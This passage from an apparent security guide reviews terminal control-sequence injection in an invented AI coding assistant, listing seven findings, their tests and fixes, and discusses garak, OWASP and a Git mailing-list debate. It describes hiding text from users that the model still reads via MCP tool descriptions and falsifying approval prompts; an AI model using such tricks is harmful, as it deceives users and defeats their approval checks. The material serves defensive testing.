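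These numbers describe the model's behaviour, so they don't apply to a filter or a relayed file. For those, one run of each case is enough as long as the test controls how the text is divided into pieces. An application should not pass just because its model rarely writes the escape byte. A model update could suddenly change that rate, and the application's developers may have no control over the update.

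### A worked example

The invented assistant `repohelp` answers questions about a code repository. It runs Python in a remote sandbox, reads bug reports through an MCP server, and asks before running a shell command. It keeps printing tool results while an approval prompt is open. Its filter deletes complete CSI and OSC sequences from the model's answers, program output, tool descriptions and file names.

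The review finds seven problems.

| Source | What the bytes show | Severity | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MK01: model's answer | raw when the sequence arrives in pieces | medium | no raw sequence in any of the 16 divisions |
| MK02: Python output | removed from the screen, raw in the log | medium | no active control characters in the log |
| MK03: Python error messages | raw on the screen | high | the same display filter as for other output |
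| MK04: text of a bug report | raw on the screen after a second JSON parse | high | filtering after the last decoding step |
| MK05: MCP tool description | "probe" missing from the screen but present in the model's input | medium | the user can see all the text the model receives |
| MK06: file name in the approval prompt | removed, so two different files look the same | medium | control characters in names are visible |
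| MK07: any answer sent through a pipe | raw | medium | filtering on by default, with an option to turn it off |

In the first problem, the filter examines each piece of an answer separately, so it catches the colour code when it arrives whole but misses it in the other 15 arrangements. When the reviewer asks the real model to repeat MK01 from a file, no raw sequence reaches the screen in 59 runs. From that result alone, the reviewer would estimate a rate below 5%, but with the stub they can demonstrate the flaw in a few seconds.

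MK03 gets through because `repohelp` prints error messages with a separate function. A Python error message can quote a line from a repository file, so whoever wrote that file can reach the terminal. The severity is high because the message can arrive during an approval prompt and falsify it, as a tool title could in OpenClaw.

MK04 passes through the filter in printable form because the MCP server returns each bug report as JSON inside another JSON message. `repohelp` parses the outer message, filters the text, and only then parses the report, which turns `\u001b` into an escape byte. Bright Security's scanner looks inside nested JSON for the same reason. Anyone who can file a bug report can exploit this flaw in `repohelp`.

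A reviewer can detect the MK05 problem only by comparing the screen with the stub's record of the model's input. The filter deletes the whole title sequence, including the word "probe", but the model receives the original description. An attacker could hide an instruction in the same place.

The MK06 test uses two files, one named `report.txt` and one with the same name but a colour code inserted in the middle. The prompt displays both as `report.txt`, so the user can approve the wrong one. MITRE lists a real application with this fault.

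In MK07, `repohelp` turns off its filter when it detects a pipe, because the developers reasoned that a program receiving the answer would need it unchanged. But a user who runs `repohelp` with `| tee answer.txt` both saves the answer and prints it in the terminal, so `tee` passes the raw control sequence on to the screen.

One shared function that converts control characters to visible text, applied after all decoding, would fix the display problems. The log writer should use it too. For MK07, the function should run by default even when the output goes to a pipe. After the repair, the reviewer repeats every test and checks that each marker arrived. The developers can add the filter and stub tests to their automatic build, since these take almost no time to run, and repeat the slower model tests when the model changes.

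### What garak and OWASP leave out

The probes in garak help a developer estimate the risk from direct output. Its control-sequence module has no probe for program output, tool results, logs or approval prompts, and it doesn't test an application's filter. All seven problems in `repohelp` could exist even if the model had a perfect garak score.

Bright Security's scanner partly covers the gap by checking what MCP servers return. However, it counts a control sequence only if it survives in a field that the model reads, and it skips error responses, which an assistant may print in the user's terminal.

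ATHelper's *Four CVEs in a week, all the same shape* applies OWASP's category of improper output handling to flaws from May 2026 and lists databases, Python, shells and browser pages as the dangerous destinations. Neither this list nor OWASP's own 2025 examples include terminals. A team that builds its checklist from such examples has to add terminals and relayed output itself.

Reviewers should give a category's name as well as its number, because the numbers can change from one edition to the next. garak labels its two prompting probes LLM01, LLM02 and LLM05 without giving an edition.

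### Whether the terminal's maker should fix it

Developers who receive such findings may object that terminals shouldn't act on dangerous sequences. Git's developers have argued about this since at least January 2025. When a user downloads code from a server, Git prints the server's messages with the prefix `remote:`. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-52005* (2025), Git printed them directly to the error stream, which usually goes to a terminal.

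In *CVE-2024-52005 status?*, Klausner (2025) asked Git's mailing list which version had fixed the flaw. A Git developer, brian m. carlson, replied that the project had decided it wasn't a vulnerability. Carlson gave the example of a link that runs a program when clicked, which is a fault in the terminal because opening a web address should never run code. The flaw in Warp under WSL fits that description well.

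Moore put the responsibility on terminals for a more practical reason. He called filtering all data before display the ideal solution, but thought nobody could guarantee that every command-line tool would do it. He wanted terminals to turn off any feature that gave printed text access to files or the command line. Konsole and gnome-terminal resisted the main attacks in his tests, and he noted that neither was meant to support as many features as other terminals.

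Filtering in the application also has a drawback. Some servers run build tools when a user uploads code, and those tools print control sequences to redraw progress bars and create links. Carlson argued that removing the sequences would break this output in ways users would find hard to diagnose.

Johannes Schindelin (2025), who had proposed filtering the messages, answered these points in the mailing-list thread *Sanitize sideband channel messages*. In his view, a terminal is meant to obey the bytes it receives, and a program must send control characters only on purpose. He noted that the archiving program `tar` and the download program cURL already clean their output. Without filtering in Git, a hostile server could erase the `remote:` prefix and imitate one of Git's own prompts.

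Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, objected that a server could ask the user in plain words to run a malicious command. Schindelin agreed that Git can't protect people who follow such instructions. But the objection is weaker for an approval prompt, because plain words can't erase the command the user is about to approve.

Schindelin has the better argument about deception. A terminal has to support moving the cursor and erasing lines because text editors need those functions, and it can't distinguish an editor's sequences from those in a stranger's web page. The application can, because it obtained the text. The terminal's maker has the stronger duty when printed text can read the clipboard or start a program, because a fix in the terminal protects users of every application. An application that neutralises all control sequences in outside text would usually block these attacks too, even if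 its developers didn't know about iTerm2's private messages.

Relying on terminals alone would also be optimistic. G-Research found flaws that let attackers run code in terminals on nearly all platforms, including mobile phones. The blog post *Terminal Emulator Security* (2026) describes vt-houdini, a tool that probes a terminal for such problems when the user connects to it. The versions of kitty and Konsole in the current Debian release passed on its author's computer, but the post argues that the risk will remain because terminals often have to display data from hostile sources.

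Git's developers have moved towards a compromise. According to another message in the same thread, the proposed filter lets colours through and shows other control characters in caret notation. Git for Windows adopted the change in version 2.47.1(2), but most reviewers of the main project feared that it would disrupt existing uses. In March 2026, Hamano himself posted a version that would not turn filtering on by default until Git 3.0.

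An agent's developers have less reason than Git's to delay filtering, because they don't have years of server scripts that depend on unfiltered output. They also need a stricter rule than Git's, because colour codes from outside sources can hide text from the user that the model still reads.
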